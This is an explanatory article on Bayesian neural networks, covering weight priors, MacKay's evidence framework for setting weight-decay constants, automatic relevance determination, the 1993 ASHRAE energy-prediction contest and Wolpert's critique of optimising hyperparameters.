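# Bayesian neural networks: choosing hyperparameters by the evidence, and the uncertainty of learned weights

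## What does it mean to treat a network's weights as uncertain?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Instead of the single value per weight that an ordinary trained network has, it has a range of values, some more probable than others, and its prediction is an average over that range. The averaging gives each prediction an error bar, which usually widens where training data are sparse. Researchers in physics, statistics and computer science worked out the main ideas between about 1989 and 1995, on networks that were tiny by later standards. They hoped to control a network's complexity without holding back data to check it, and to know how far to trust its outputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still defines a Bayesian network by its distribution over weights.

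### From training error to weight decay

A feedforward network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With one layer of $H$ such units between input and output, the tanh function as the curve, and a single output, the whole network is the formula

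$$y(x,w)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\tanh\Big(a_j+\sum_i u_{ji}x_i\Big).$$

$w$ stands for all the adjustable numbers, including the biases, and each setting of $w$ gives a different function. The units in the middle are called hidden units. With enough of them, a network of this form can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

Training starts from a data set $D$ of $N$ examples, each an input $x_n$ with a target $t_n$, the output that someone measured for that input. The training error adds up the misfit:

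$$E_D(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y(x_n,w)-t_n\big)^2.$$

A training program uses back-propagation to compute the slope of this error with respect to every weight, moves each weight slightly downhill, and repeats.

Measured targets usually contain noise, and a flexible network can fit the noise along with the underlying regularity. This overfitting gives the network a low training error but poor predictions on new inputs. In the 1992 conference paper *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units to find the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, using 200 noisy examples. With ordinary back-propagation, the error on 200 new cases fell at first, then rose as training continued.

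One remedy is to keep some examples out of training as a validation set, watch the error on them, and stop when it starts to climb. Those examples then do nothing to set the weights, which hurts when data are scarce. Another remedy is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The program now minimises

$$M(w)=\beta E_D(w)+\alpha E_W(w),\qquad E_W(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2.$$

Small weights keep each tanh unit near the straight middle part of its curve, so the function bends gently. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters, which affect learning but are not weights. With too little decay the network still overfits, and too much flattens the real pattern. The training error can't show the right amount, since it is always lowest with no penalty. So weight decay seems to need a validation set as well. Neal's network had three decay constants, one for each group of weights, and choosing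 them by trial and error would mean retraining the network for every combination.

### Bayes' rule for weights

So far weight decay is only a recipe. Nothing explains why the penalty should be a sum of squares, or what $\alpha$ measures. Probability theory answers both questions. Let $P(w)$ be the prior, a distribution over weight settings before anyone looks at the data, and let $P(D\mid w)$ be the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the targets in $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

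$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}.$$

The probabilities express the modeller's degrees of belief about which weights best describe the process behind the data, not random variation in the weights themselves. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, justified this use of probability with a 1946 result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that degrees of belief that meet a few simple consistency conditions must obey the ordinary rules of probability.

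Bishop's derivation of the link to conventional training needs only two assumptions. Suppose first that each target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, that is, noise with the bell-shaped distribution, of variance $1/\beta$. One target then has probability density

$$P(t\mid x,w)=\sqrt{\tfrac{\beta}{2\pi}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(y(x,w)-t\big)^2\Big).$$

If the noise is independent from one example to the next, the densities multiply and the exponents add, so $P(D\mid w)\propto\exp(-\beta E_D)$. Minimising squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood under Gaussian noise, where $\beta$ is the noise precision, one over the noise variance. Squared error is a poor choice when the noise is not Gaussian, for instance when a few targets are wildly wrong. For classification, the usual likelihood is a probability for each class, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy,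 the standard training error for classifiers, as described in *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025).

Now suppose also that the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. Then $P(w)\propto\exp(-\alpha E_W)$, and the product of prior and likelihood is

$$P(w\mid D)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta E_D(w)-\alpha E_W(w)\big)=\exp\!\big(-M(w)\big).$$

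The posterior is highest where $M$ is lowest, so if training with weight decay reaches the lowest minimum, it finds the weights at the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The penalty is a sum of squares because the prior is Gaussian. The prior's precision is $\alpha$, so a large $\alpha$ expresses a belief that the weights are close to zero.

Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ affects where the posterior peaks. Doubling both constants leaves the MAP estimate unchanged but makes the posterior narrower. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a single trained network, but it changes the error bars because the width of the posterior sets them.

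The Gaussian prior is convenient for calculation but hard to justify. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, conceded that a prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". People may have a view on how smooth a function is, but hardly on the value of any particular weight. Bishop's advice was to keep the prior broad. Gaussian priors are still the convention. For a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *probly* (2026) used a zero-mean prior with standard deviation 0.5, which is $\alpha=4$. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, it centred the prior on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That prior does carry knowledge, but the knowledge comes from earlier training rather than from anyone's beliefs about weights.

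### Averaging instead of choosing

A program that stops at the MAP estimate throws away the rest of the posterior. The Bayesian prediction for a new input $x$ keeps all of it:

$$P(t\mid x,D)=\int P(t\mid x,w)\,P(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the predictive distribution, an average of the predictions from every setting of the weights, each weighted by its posterior probability. The average is sharp where the probable settings agree and spreads out where they disagree. If the posterior is one very narrow peak, the integral reduces to the prediction of the MAP network, so the conventional practice of using a single set of weights is a special case.

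The denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral too:

$$P(D)=\int P(D\mid w)\,P(w)\,dw.$$

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) uses the term "evidence" for the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The evidence is constant with respect to $w$, so people commonly ignore it when finding $w$. But it depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the network's architecture, so we can use it to compare different choices of them.

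The spread of the predictive distribution has two sources: noise in the targets, which would remain even if someone knew the weights exactly, and uncertainty about the weights, which comes from having too few examples to determine them. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun (1991) separated the two by considering a limiting case in which a mathematical function generates the data without noise. The output for a new input can still be uncertain, because many weight settings fit the examples equally well. They attributed this to too little data rather than poor data. The uncertainty due to limited data is called "epistemic" in current papers, including *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which applies the idea to large language models. The noise is usually called "aleatoric". More examples of the same sort shrink the epistemic part towards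 zero but do not change the noise.

### One weight, three data points

A model with a single weight, $y=wx$, is small enough to do in full. Let the prior on $w$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $\alpha=1$, and let the noise have standard deviation 0.5, so $\beta=4$. Before any data, $w$ lies between about −2 and 2 with 95% probability. Three measurements arrive: targets of 0.5 and 1.5, both at $x=1$, and a target of 2.5 at $x=2$. Then

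$$M(w)=2\big[(w-0.5)^2+(w-1.5)^2+(2w-2.5)^2\big]+\tfrac12w^2=12.5\,(w-1.12)^2+1.82.$$

The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-M)$, which makes it a Gaussian with mean 1.12 and variance $1/25$, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Least squares without a penalty would give $w=7/6\approx1.17$, so the prior has pulled the estimate slightly towards zero. The 95% range has shrunk to roughly 0.72 to 1.52.

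The predictive distribution at a new input $x$ is also Gaussian, with mean $1.12x$ and variance $1/\beta+x^2/25$. The first term of the variance comes from the noise, and the second from the uncertainty in the weight.

| Input $x$ | Mean prediction | Variance from noise | Variance from the weight | Error bar (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
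| 5 | 5.60 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Noise accounts for nearly all of the error bar close to the data, but at $x=5$, well beyond the data, uncertainty in the weight accounts for four fifths of the variance. Taking each of the three measurements a hundred times, with fresh noise each time, would reduce the standard deviation of the weight to 0.02 and the error bar at $x=5$ to 0.51, almost all of it due to noise. These figures hold only if the true relation is a straight line through the origin. If it bends past $x=2$, the prediction at $x=5$ is wrong, and the error bar does not account for that error.

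The evidence for this model, as a probability density for the three targets, is 0.016. The likelihood at the best-fitting weight is 0.158, about ten times higher. The evidence is lower because it averages the likelihood over the whole prior, and most weights between −2 and 2 fit the data badly.

### Why a network is harder

Every integral in the example had an exact answer because $M$ was a quadratic function of $w$, and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. MacKay pointed out that the same holds for any model that is linear in its parameters, however many it has. But $M$ is not quadratic in the weights inside a tanh unit, and in general no formula exists for the integral of $\exp(-M)$ over them.

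Averaging over the weights by brute force is infeasible. Neal's robot-arm network has 82 adjustable numbers, including biases, so trying ten values for each would take $10^{82}$ evaluations of the training error. The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit. With 16 hidden units, each peak therefore has about $1.4\times10^{18}$ identical copies. The copies don't affect the average because they all give the same predictions, but a posterior can also have peaks that correspond to different functions, and a complete average has to include those. Faster computers have not solved the problem. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still lists the evidence as intractable because it is an integral over all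 possible parameter configurations. In practice, people fit a simpler distribution to the posterior or draw samples from it.

### Where the idea came from

Physicists derived the exponential form differently. In 1989 Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla required that minimising the training error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood. Because errors add across examples while probabilities multiply, the likelihood must be an exponential of minus the error. This is the Gibbs distribution from physics, which gives the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature from that state's energy; here the states are networks and the error corresponds to energy. Levin, Tishby and Solla (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, used the distribution to calculate the probability of predicting a new example correctly, and used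 that probability to choose between architectures. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, rederived the theory without statistical mechanics. On the elementary problem of estimating one constant from noisy measurements, they found that the theory differed from conventional Bayesian estimation only in its measure of performance.

Denker and LeCun, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted probabilities because their network read handwritten digits, and a system that reads a whole string of characters needs the probability of the second-best candidate for each one. They approximated the distribution over weights by a Gaussian around the trained values, set its width from the second derivatives of the error, and calculated how much the outputs would vary across that distribution. Buntine and Weigend (1991), in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, applied similar approximations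 to more problems. They interpreted the penalty term as a prior and also addressed error bars, the pruning of insignificant weights, the comparison of network structures and missing values in the training data.

Denker and LeCun's error bars depended on a constant $\beta$, their overall confidence in the data, which they admitted was "not as easily measurable as we would like". Stephen Gull and John Skilling already had a Bayesian method for estimating such constants from the data. They worked on reconstructing images from noisy data, where the analyst also has to decide how strongly to regularise. MacKay, then a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, credited the framework of *Bayesian Interpolation* to Gull and Skilling, and traced the comparison of models by their evidence back to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in 1939. In his 1991 conference paper *Bayesian Model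 Comparison and Backprop Nets*, he applied the method to neural networks to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

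## How can training data alone set the strength of weight decay?

MacKay treated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as unknowns and applied Bayes' rule to them as well as to the weights. The data inform their values through the evidence, which is low when the decay is too weak or too strong. The one-weight model $y=wx$ shows this. With a prior of standard deviation 1, the evidence for the three measured targets was 0.016. A prior ten times wider lets the weight fit the targets slightly better, but the evidence drops to 0.003 because most of that prior covers weights that fit badly. A prior ten times narrower gives very little probability to the weights that fit well, and the evidence drops to 0.0000003. The best width lies between these extremes, and finding it doesn't require a validation set.

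### Three levels of inference

The barest statement of the scheme is by MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, where Bayes' rule appears three times. Write $\mathcal H$ for the whole model, meaning the architecture together with the assumed forms of the prior and the noise. With $\beta$ included, the three levels are

$$P(w\mid D,\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)=\frac{P(D\mid w,\beta,\mathcal H)\,P(w\mid\alpha,\mathcal H)}{P(D\mid\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)}\qquad\text{(weights)}$$

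$$P(\alpha,\beta\mid D,\mathcal H)=\frac{P(D\mid\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)\,P(\alpha,\beta\mid\mathcal H)}{P(D\mid\mathcal H)}\qquad\text{(hyperparameters)}$$

$$P(\mathcal H\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\mathcal H)\,P(\mathcal H)\qquad\text{(models)}$$

The normalising constant at each level of inference is the evidence for the next level. The denominator in Bayes' rule for the weights, $P(D\mid\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)$, becomes the likelihood for the hyperparameters, the only factor in that rule's numerator that depends on the data. The denominator for the hyperparameters, $P(D\mid\mathcal H)$, becomes the likelihood of the model $\mathcal H$.

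MacKay gave $\log\alpha$ and $\log\beta$ a flat prior, to express that even their order of magnitude is unknown. The most probable values are then the ones with the highest evidence, and the program substitutes them into the first equation to get the posterior over weights. Strictly, it should average over all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Wolpert objected in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* that this averaging can be done exactly.

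The evidence can compare models that use different kinds of curve. In one demonstration, MacKay generated noisy data from a quadratic multiplied by a bell curve, then computed the evidence for polynomials, splines, sums of fixed bumps, neural networks and the family that had produced the data. The true family had a natural log evidence of 42.2, compared with 27.1 for the next best model and 25.7 for the best neural network, which had six hidden units. If all the models were equally probable beforehand, the difference of about 15 makes the true family more than a million times as probable as the next best model.

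### The log evidence, term by term

Let $N$ be the number of targets and $k$ the number of weights. The Gaussian noise model and the Gaussian prior have exact normalising constants,

$$Z_D=\Big(\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\Big)^{N/2},\qquad Z_W=\Big(\frac{2\pi}{\alpha}\Big)^{k/2},$$

so likelihood times prior is $\exp(-M(w))/(Z_DZ_W)$. Integrating over the weights gives

$$P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=\frac{Z_M}{Z_D\,Z_W},\qquad Z_M=\int e^{-M(w)}\,dw.$$

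*Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) still presents the evidence in this form, and calls $Z_D$ and $Z_W$ partition functions, the physicists' name for normalising constants.

For a network, $Z_M$ has no formula. The Laplace approximation replaces $M$ by the quadratic that matches it at its minimum $w_{\rm MP}$:

$$M(w)\approx M(w_{\rm MP})+\tfrac12(w-w_{\rm MP})^{\mathsf T}A\,(w-w_{\rm MP}).$$

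$A$ is the Hessian of $M$, the matrix of its second derivatives, and it records how sharply $M$ curves in each direction. The posterior becomes a Gaussian with covariance matrix $A^{-1}$, and its integral is standard:

$$Z_M\approx e^{-M(w_{\rm MP})}\,(2\pi)^{k/2}\,(\det A)^{-1/2}.$$

After taking logarithms, the factors of $2\pi$ that belong to the weights cancel, leaving

$$\log P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)\approx-\beta E_D-\alpha E_W-\tfrac12\log\det A+\tfrac k2\log\alpha+\tfrac N2\log\beta-\tfrac N2\log2\pi,$$

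with $E_D$ and $E_W$ evaluated at $w_{\rm MP}$.

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $-\beta E_D$ | Data fit | How closely the trained network matches the targets |
| $-\alpha E_W$ | Weight penalty | How far the trained weights lie from zero, in units of the prior's width |
| $-\tfrac12\log\det A$ | Log-determinant | The volume of weight space that the posterior occupies |
| $\tfrac k2\log\alpha$ | Prior normaliser | The volume that the prior occupies (a wider prior makes this term smaller) |
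| $\tfrac N2\log\beta-\tfrac N2\log2\pi$ | Noise normaliser | The spread of the noise distribution |

The data fit and the noise normaliser together are the log likelihood of the trained network. The other three terms are the logarithm of the Occam factor. If $\lambda_a$ is the curvature of $\beta E_D$ along direction $a$, the prior adds $\alpha$ to the curvature in every direction, and

$$\text{Occam factor}=e^{-\alpha E_W}\prod_{a=1}^{k}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_a+\alpha}}.$$

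Each square root is the posterior's width in one direction divided by the prior's width. In the one-weight model, the posterior standard deviation was 0.2 and the prior's was 1, so this ratio is 0.2. Multiplying it by $e^{-\alpha E_W}$, which is 0.53, gives an Occam factor of 0.107. Multiplying that by the likelihood at the MAP weight, 0.154, gives the evidence, 0.016.

MacKay described a model as a collection of equivalent submodels, only one of which remains once the data arrive. The Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels. If the data narrow a direction in weight space to a hundredth of its prior range, the Occam factor reduces the model's evidence by a factor of 100. Directions in which the log likelihood has almost no curvature don't reduce the evidence, because the posterior is as wide as the prior there.

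### Spreading probability over data sets

MacKay also drew a graph to show why a flexible model can have lower evidence than a simple one. The horizontal axis represents all possible data sets. Each model has a curve showing its evidence for each data set, and the area under every curve is one. A simple model has a tall, narrow curve because it can explain few data sets, while a flexible model can explain many more, so its curve is low and broad. If both can explain the actual data set, the simple model has higher evidence.

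*A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) computes the evidence of four models for every possible data set in a small problem. Nine points form a three-by-three grid, and each has one of two labels, which makes 512 possible data sets. One model has no weights and gives every labelling the same probability, 1/512. The other three are logistic regressions, which divide the grid with a straight line. The first has one weight, for the horizontal coordinate. The second has two weights, one for each coordinate, and the third adds a bias that lets the line miss the centre. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10, and Murray and Ghahramani estimated the evidence by averaging the likelihood over 100 million weight settings drawn from this prior.

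When the two left-hand columns have one label and the right-hand column the other, the one-weight model has the highest evidence. Its definition implies evidence of about 0.05, some 26 times that of the uniform model. The model with a bias can shift its line to separate these labels, so its best settings fit them better than any setting of the two-weight model. Its evidence is still lower than the two-weight model's, because only carefully chosen settings fit this well. The model with a bias has the highest evidence when all nine labels are the same, a pattern the models without a bias cannot reproduce. The uniform model has the highest evidence when no straight line comes close to separating the labels.

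The computed curves were messier than MacKay's sketch. The two most probable data sets under the model with a bias were among the least probable under the one-weight and two-weight models, so the data sets could not be put in a single order from simple to complex. Flexibility also did not always increase with the number of weights, since the uniform model has none but spreads its probability most evenly. MacKay had found something similar in curve fitting, where adding fixed bumps beyond a certain number brought no further Occam penalty because they allowed no significantly new curves.

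A model can have high evidence and still be implausible. MacKay's example was a hypothesis that the physicist E. T. Jaynes named "Sure Thing", which predicts exactly the data that occurred. No model can have higher evidence. We reject it only because one such hypothesis was available beforehand for every possible data set, so each deserves a minute prior probability. Evidence is a fair way to rank models that someone could have proposed without seeing the data. For such models, MacKay proved that the true model has higher log evidence than any other fixed model, on average over the data sets the true model generates. The proof doesn't apply when every model being compared is wrong.

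### Counting the weights that the data determine

To find the best $\alpha$, take axes in weight space along the eigenvectors of the Hessian of $\beta E_D$. These are the directions in which the curvatures $\lambda_a$ act independently of one another. The log-determinant is then a sum, $\log\det A=\sum_a\log(\lambda_a+\alpha)$. At the minimum of $M$, a small shift in the weights leaves $M$ unchanged, so only the places where $\alpha$ appears explicitly contribute to the derivative of the log evidence:

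$$-\tfrac12\sum_a w_a^2-\tfrac12\sum_a\frac{1}{\lambda_a+\alpha}+\frac{k}{2\alpha}=0.$$

Multiplying by $2\alpha$ and rearranging gives

$$\alpha\sum_a w_a^2=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_a+\alpha}\Big)=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha}\equiv\gamma.$$

Each term in $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the data curve the error much more sharply than the prior does, and close to 0 when the prior dominates. Their sum is the effective number of parameters, and the update for the prior precision is

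$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\sum_a w_a^2}.$$

The formula estimates the prior's variance, $1/\alpha$, in the usual way, by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of measurements. Only $\gamma$ of the weights count as measurements, because the prior holds the rest near zero and they carry almost no information about its variance. Dividing by $k$, the total number of weights, would make the decay too strong.

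The same steps work for $\beta$. Every $\lambda_a$ is proportional to $\beta$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $2\beta E_D=N-\gamma$, or

$$\beta=\frac{N-\gamma}{\sum_n\big(y(x_n,w)-t_n\big)^2}.$$

A network fits some of the noise, so its residuals underestimate the noise level. Each weight that the data determine lowers the sum of squared residuals by roughly one noise variance. Subtracting $\gamma$ from $N$ corrects for this, just as statisticians divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$ to estimate a variance when they have also estimated the mean. Both updates are exact conditions for a model that is linear in its weights, but in a network the curvatures change with the weights, which the derivation ignores.

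### The updates at work on three weights

Suppose a model has three weights, along directions with curvatures $\lambda=100$, 10 and 0.1, and that training without any decay would set them to 1.5, 1.2 and 3. With decay, the error and the penalty balance at

$$w_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha}\times(\text{unregularised weight}).$$

Starting from $\alpha=1$ and holding $\beta$ fixed, the updates settle almost at once:

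| Round | $\alpha$ used | Weights | $\gamma$ | New $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.485, 1.091, 0.273 | 1.990 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 1.491, 1.135, 0.445 | 2.089 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 1.492, 1.136, 0.453 | 2.092 | 0.562 |

The third weight was the largest but loses 85% of its value, while the first loses less than 1%, because $\beta E_D$ has much less curvature along the third weight. On the data alone, the standard error of a weight is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_a}$, which is 0.1 for the first weight and 3.2 for the third. The third weight's estimate of 3 is therefore hardly distinguishable from zero, and shrinking it to 0.45 adds only 0.33 to $\beta E_D$. Setting the first weight to zero would add 112.5. The final $\gamma$ of 2.09 is the sum of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.15, so the data determine about two of the three weights.

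With so few weights, $\alpha$ remains uncertain. MacKay's approximate error bar on $\log\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. Here that is 0.98, or a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If the data determined fifty weights, the factor would be 1.2.

A validation set can determine $\alpha$ less precisely than the evidence does. MacKay fitted a curve built from 60 fixed bumps to 37 noisy points. The evidence was highest at $\alpha=2.5$, with an error bar from 1.3 to 5.0. He then found the $\alpha$ that gave the lowest error on each of two test sets, both more than twice as large as the training set. These two values differed by more than the width of the error bar.

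### Training a network this way

For a neural network, the complete procedure alternates between training and updating:

1. Choose starting values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and small random weights.
2. Minimise $M(w)$ with these constants.
3. Compute the Hessian of $\beta E_D$ at the trained weights, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_a$, and add up $\gamma$.
4. Set $\alpha=\gamma/\sum w^2$ and $\beta=(N-\gamma)/\sum(y-t)^2$.
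5. Go back to step 2 from the current weights, and stop when the two constants no longer change.
6. Compute the log evidence, repeat from other random starts and with other numbers of hidden units, and compare.

MacKay reported that computing with the full matrix took no significant time for a few hundred weights. But the matrix has $k^2$ entries for $k$ weights, which makes it the main obstacle in large networks.

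The derivation assumes that training minimises $M=\beta E_D+\alpha E_W$. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that large networks now mostly use decoupled weight decay, which breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Decoupled decay shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step, separately from the gradient. Because common optimisers rescale the gradient for each weight but not the decay, training need not end at a minimum of $M$, and the decay rate is no longer the precision of a Gaussian prior.

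Another difficulty is that the Laplace approximation describes only one of the posterior's many peaks. MacKay treated each minimum that training reached as if it were a separate model, with its own $\alpha$, Hessian and evidence. A sum of Gaussians, one at each minimum, would approximate the posterior more fully. In practice, the evidence is compared only across the minima that have been found.

The identical copies of each peak are easier to deal with. A network with $H$ tanh hidden units has $2^HH!$ of them, all with the same evidence, so MacKay multiplies the evidence of one copy by their number. This adds 42 to the log evidence of a network with 16 hidden units and 16 to that of a network with 8. The correction cancels between networks of equal size, but leaving it out would bias a comparison between these two by a factor of about $e^{26}$.

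### One constant for each group of weights

A single $\alpha$ for a whole network makes the penalty depend on the units of the inputs. If someone records an input in centimetres instead of metres, the network needs weights on that input a hundred times smaller to compute the same function, while its output weights stay the same. The penalty therefore changes although the function has not. MacKay called a single decay rate for all weights inconsistent, and found that it also weakened the match between evidence and test error. His standard model had three decay rates, for the weights into the hidden units, the biases of those units and the weights to the output.

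The updates carry over with little change. For a group $c$ of $k_c$ weights,

$$\gamma_c=k_c-\alpha_c\,\mathrm{Trace}_c(A^{-1}),\qquad\alpha_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_{i\in c}w_i^2},$$

where the trace adds up the posterior variances of the weights in that group. The evidence has a gradient with respect to all the constants, so one training run can adjust them together, with no need to retrain for every combination.

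MacKay and Neal extended this grouping with automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives each input its own weight decay constant $\alpha_c$ for its outgoing weights. In a finite data set, an irrelevant input always shows some chance correlation with the target, and ordinary weight decay allows the network to fit it. Under ARD, if the weights from an input do little to explain the data, the most probable $\alpha_c$ is large and the weights shrink towards zero. The modeller can therefore include many candidate inputs and use the evidence to determine which ones matter.

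### The energy-prediction competition

ARD was publicly tested almost immediately, in a contest to predict a building's energy use. The American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran the contest from December 1992 to April 1993, and it attracted about 150 entrants. In part A, entrants received 2,926 hourly records from the last four months of 1989, with temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind as inputs, and electricity, cooling water and heating water as targets. They had to predict the targets for the next 54 days from the weather alone. In part B, they had to use the readings of four fixed sensors to predict the reading of a fifth that tracked the sun.

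The part A networks in MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* had 4 to 8 hidden units and many inputs, including the current weather, moving averages of it over periods from 2.5 to 144 hours, a holiday indicator, and the time of day, week and year. Each network had 28 decay constants and took about a day to optimise on a workstation. MacKay trained about twenty networks per target and averaged the predictions of the best.

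The organisers scored entries by the coefficient of variation, which is the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the target's mean. The table's last column is for MacKay's networks after they were trained further with the three standard constants instead of ARD.

| Target | MacKay's entry | Runner-up | Median entry | MacKay's networks, ARD off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
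| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 14.2 |
| Sun-tracking sensor (part B) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 6.2 | – |

Kreider and Haberl (1994), in *Predicting hourly building energy usage*, reported that MacKay won with an average error of 10.5% over all four targets, against 14.5% for the runner-up. On the three building targets, MacKay averaged 12.9% and the runner-up 18.5%. *Data-Driven Modeling, Control and Tools for Cyber-Physical Energy Systems* (2016) reports an average of 18.2% on the same three targets for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. That would have taken second place.

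Nearly all of the winning margin came from heating water. The relation between heating and outdoor temperature shifted between the training months and the test months. MacKay's networks predicted the shift, while most other entries had a large bias. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) lists several neural networks, including an ensemble, among the other leading entries of 1993, so using a neural network was not enough to win.

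ARD's contribution is harder to judge. Without it, the error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30% in most of the networks, as they began to overfit the less relevant inputs. The difference was small on the competition's own test data, and the networks predicted heating water better with ARD off. Without ARD, their average on the building targets, 13.0%, would still have won comfortably. But these networks had started from weights trained with ARD, and kept the inputs that ARD had helped to select. MacKay thought ARD might have contributed most by guiding that selection towards long time delays. For heating water, for instance, the 72-hour average of humidity proved relevant, but the current humidity did not.

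The win tested only part of the framework. MacKay successfully used the evidence to set the decay constants, but he had trouble computing it accurately enough to compare networks. He instead ranked them by their error on a validation set. For the building targets, that set contained three quarters of the data.

ARD is now used beyond the small networks it was designed for. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, calls it the standard device for selecting inputs in Gaussian process regression, where a length-scale for each input plays the role of $\alpha_c$. In an example with 120 data points and two inputs, one of them irrelevant, maximising the evidence gave the relevant input a length-scale of 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140. The fitted function still varied slightly along the irrelevant input, so the user has to choose a cutoff for treating an input as irrelevant.

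*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) applies the idea to groups other than inputs. Its models of the forces between atoms have one precision for the terms that involve pairs of atoms, another for triples, and so on. These models are linear in their coefficients, so the Gaussian integral that gives the evidence is exact.

Maximising the evidence is also more likely to go wrong when there are more constants to set. MacKay warned that the peak of a probability distribution in many dimensions can be unrepresentative of the whole distribution, and he relied on the relevances of different inputs being roughly independent. Cai reports that Qi and colleagues observed in 2004 that ARD can overfit when it maximises the evidence, and that they proposed choosing the relevances by how well the model predicts each training example when that example is left out.

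## Should hyperparameters be optimised or averaged over?

MacKay's procedure uses only the most probable values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead of averaging over all of them. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute criticised this shortcut in 1992, and the two sides presented their cases at a workshop in Santa Barbara the following August. In the preface to the proceedings, *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Methods* (1996), Glenn Heidbreder called the disagreement the meeting's most prominent controversy. Nobody there disputed that full averaging was the ideal, but they disagreed about how far the shortcut departs from it and whether the difference matters.

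### Wolpert's exact calculation

In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert pointed out that anyone can average over $\alpha$ with pen and paper. Let $W(w)=\sum_i w_i^2$, and let $k$ again be the number of weights (Wolpert wrote $N$). For a given $\alpha$, the Gaussian prior is proportional to $\alpha^{k/2}e^{-\alpha W/2}$. If every value of $\alpha$ is equally probable beforehand, the prior on the weights is

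$$P(w)\propto\int_0^\infty \alpha^{k/2}\,e^{-\alpha W(w)/2}\,d\alpha\;\propto\;W(w)^{-(k/2+1)}.$$

This formula is exact and stays the same for every data set, whereas the evidence procedure requires finding a new $\alpha$ each time. MacKay's own prior was flat in $\log\alpha$, which only changes the exponent from $k/2+1$ to $k/2$.

If the noise level is known, the posterior density is $e^{-\beta E_D(w)}$ times this prior. The prior is infinite at $w=0$, where the training error is large but finite, so the exact MAP estimate is $w=0$ whatever the data. Wolpert called this answer "silly" and blamed the flat prior on $\alpha$, whose total probability is infinite, but the answer is correct for the stated assumptions. The evidence procedure gives some other set of weights. Since the exact estimate is zero, Wolpert described the procedure's estimate as "in toto approximation error". An upper limit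 on $\alpha$ gives its prior a finite total probability, but if the limit is high, the peak remains very close to zero.

Averaging over the noise level as well turns the likelihood into a power of the training error. With $N$ targets, the exact MAP estimate then minimises

$$\ln E_D(w)+\frac{k+2}{N+2}\,\ln W(w).$$

The balance between fit and penalty depends only on the number of weights and the number of targets. In the evidence procedure, the corresponding factor is $\alpha/\beta$, which also depends on the target values.

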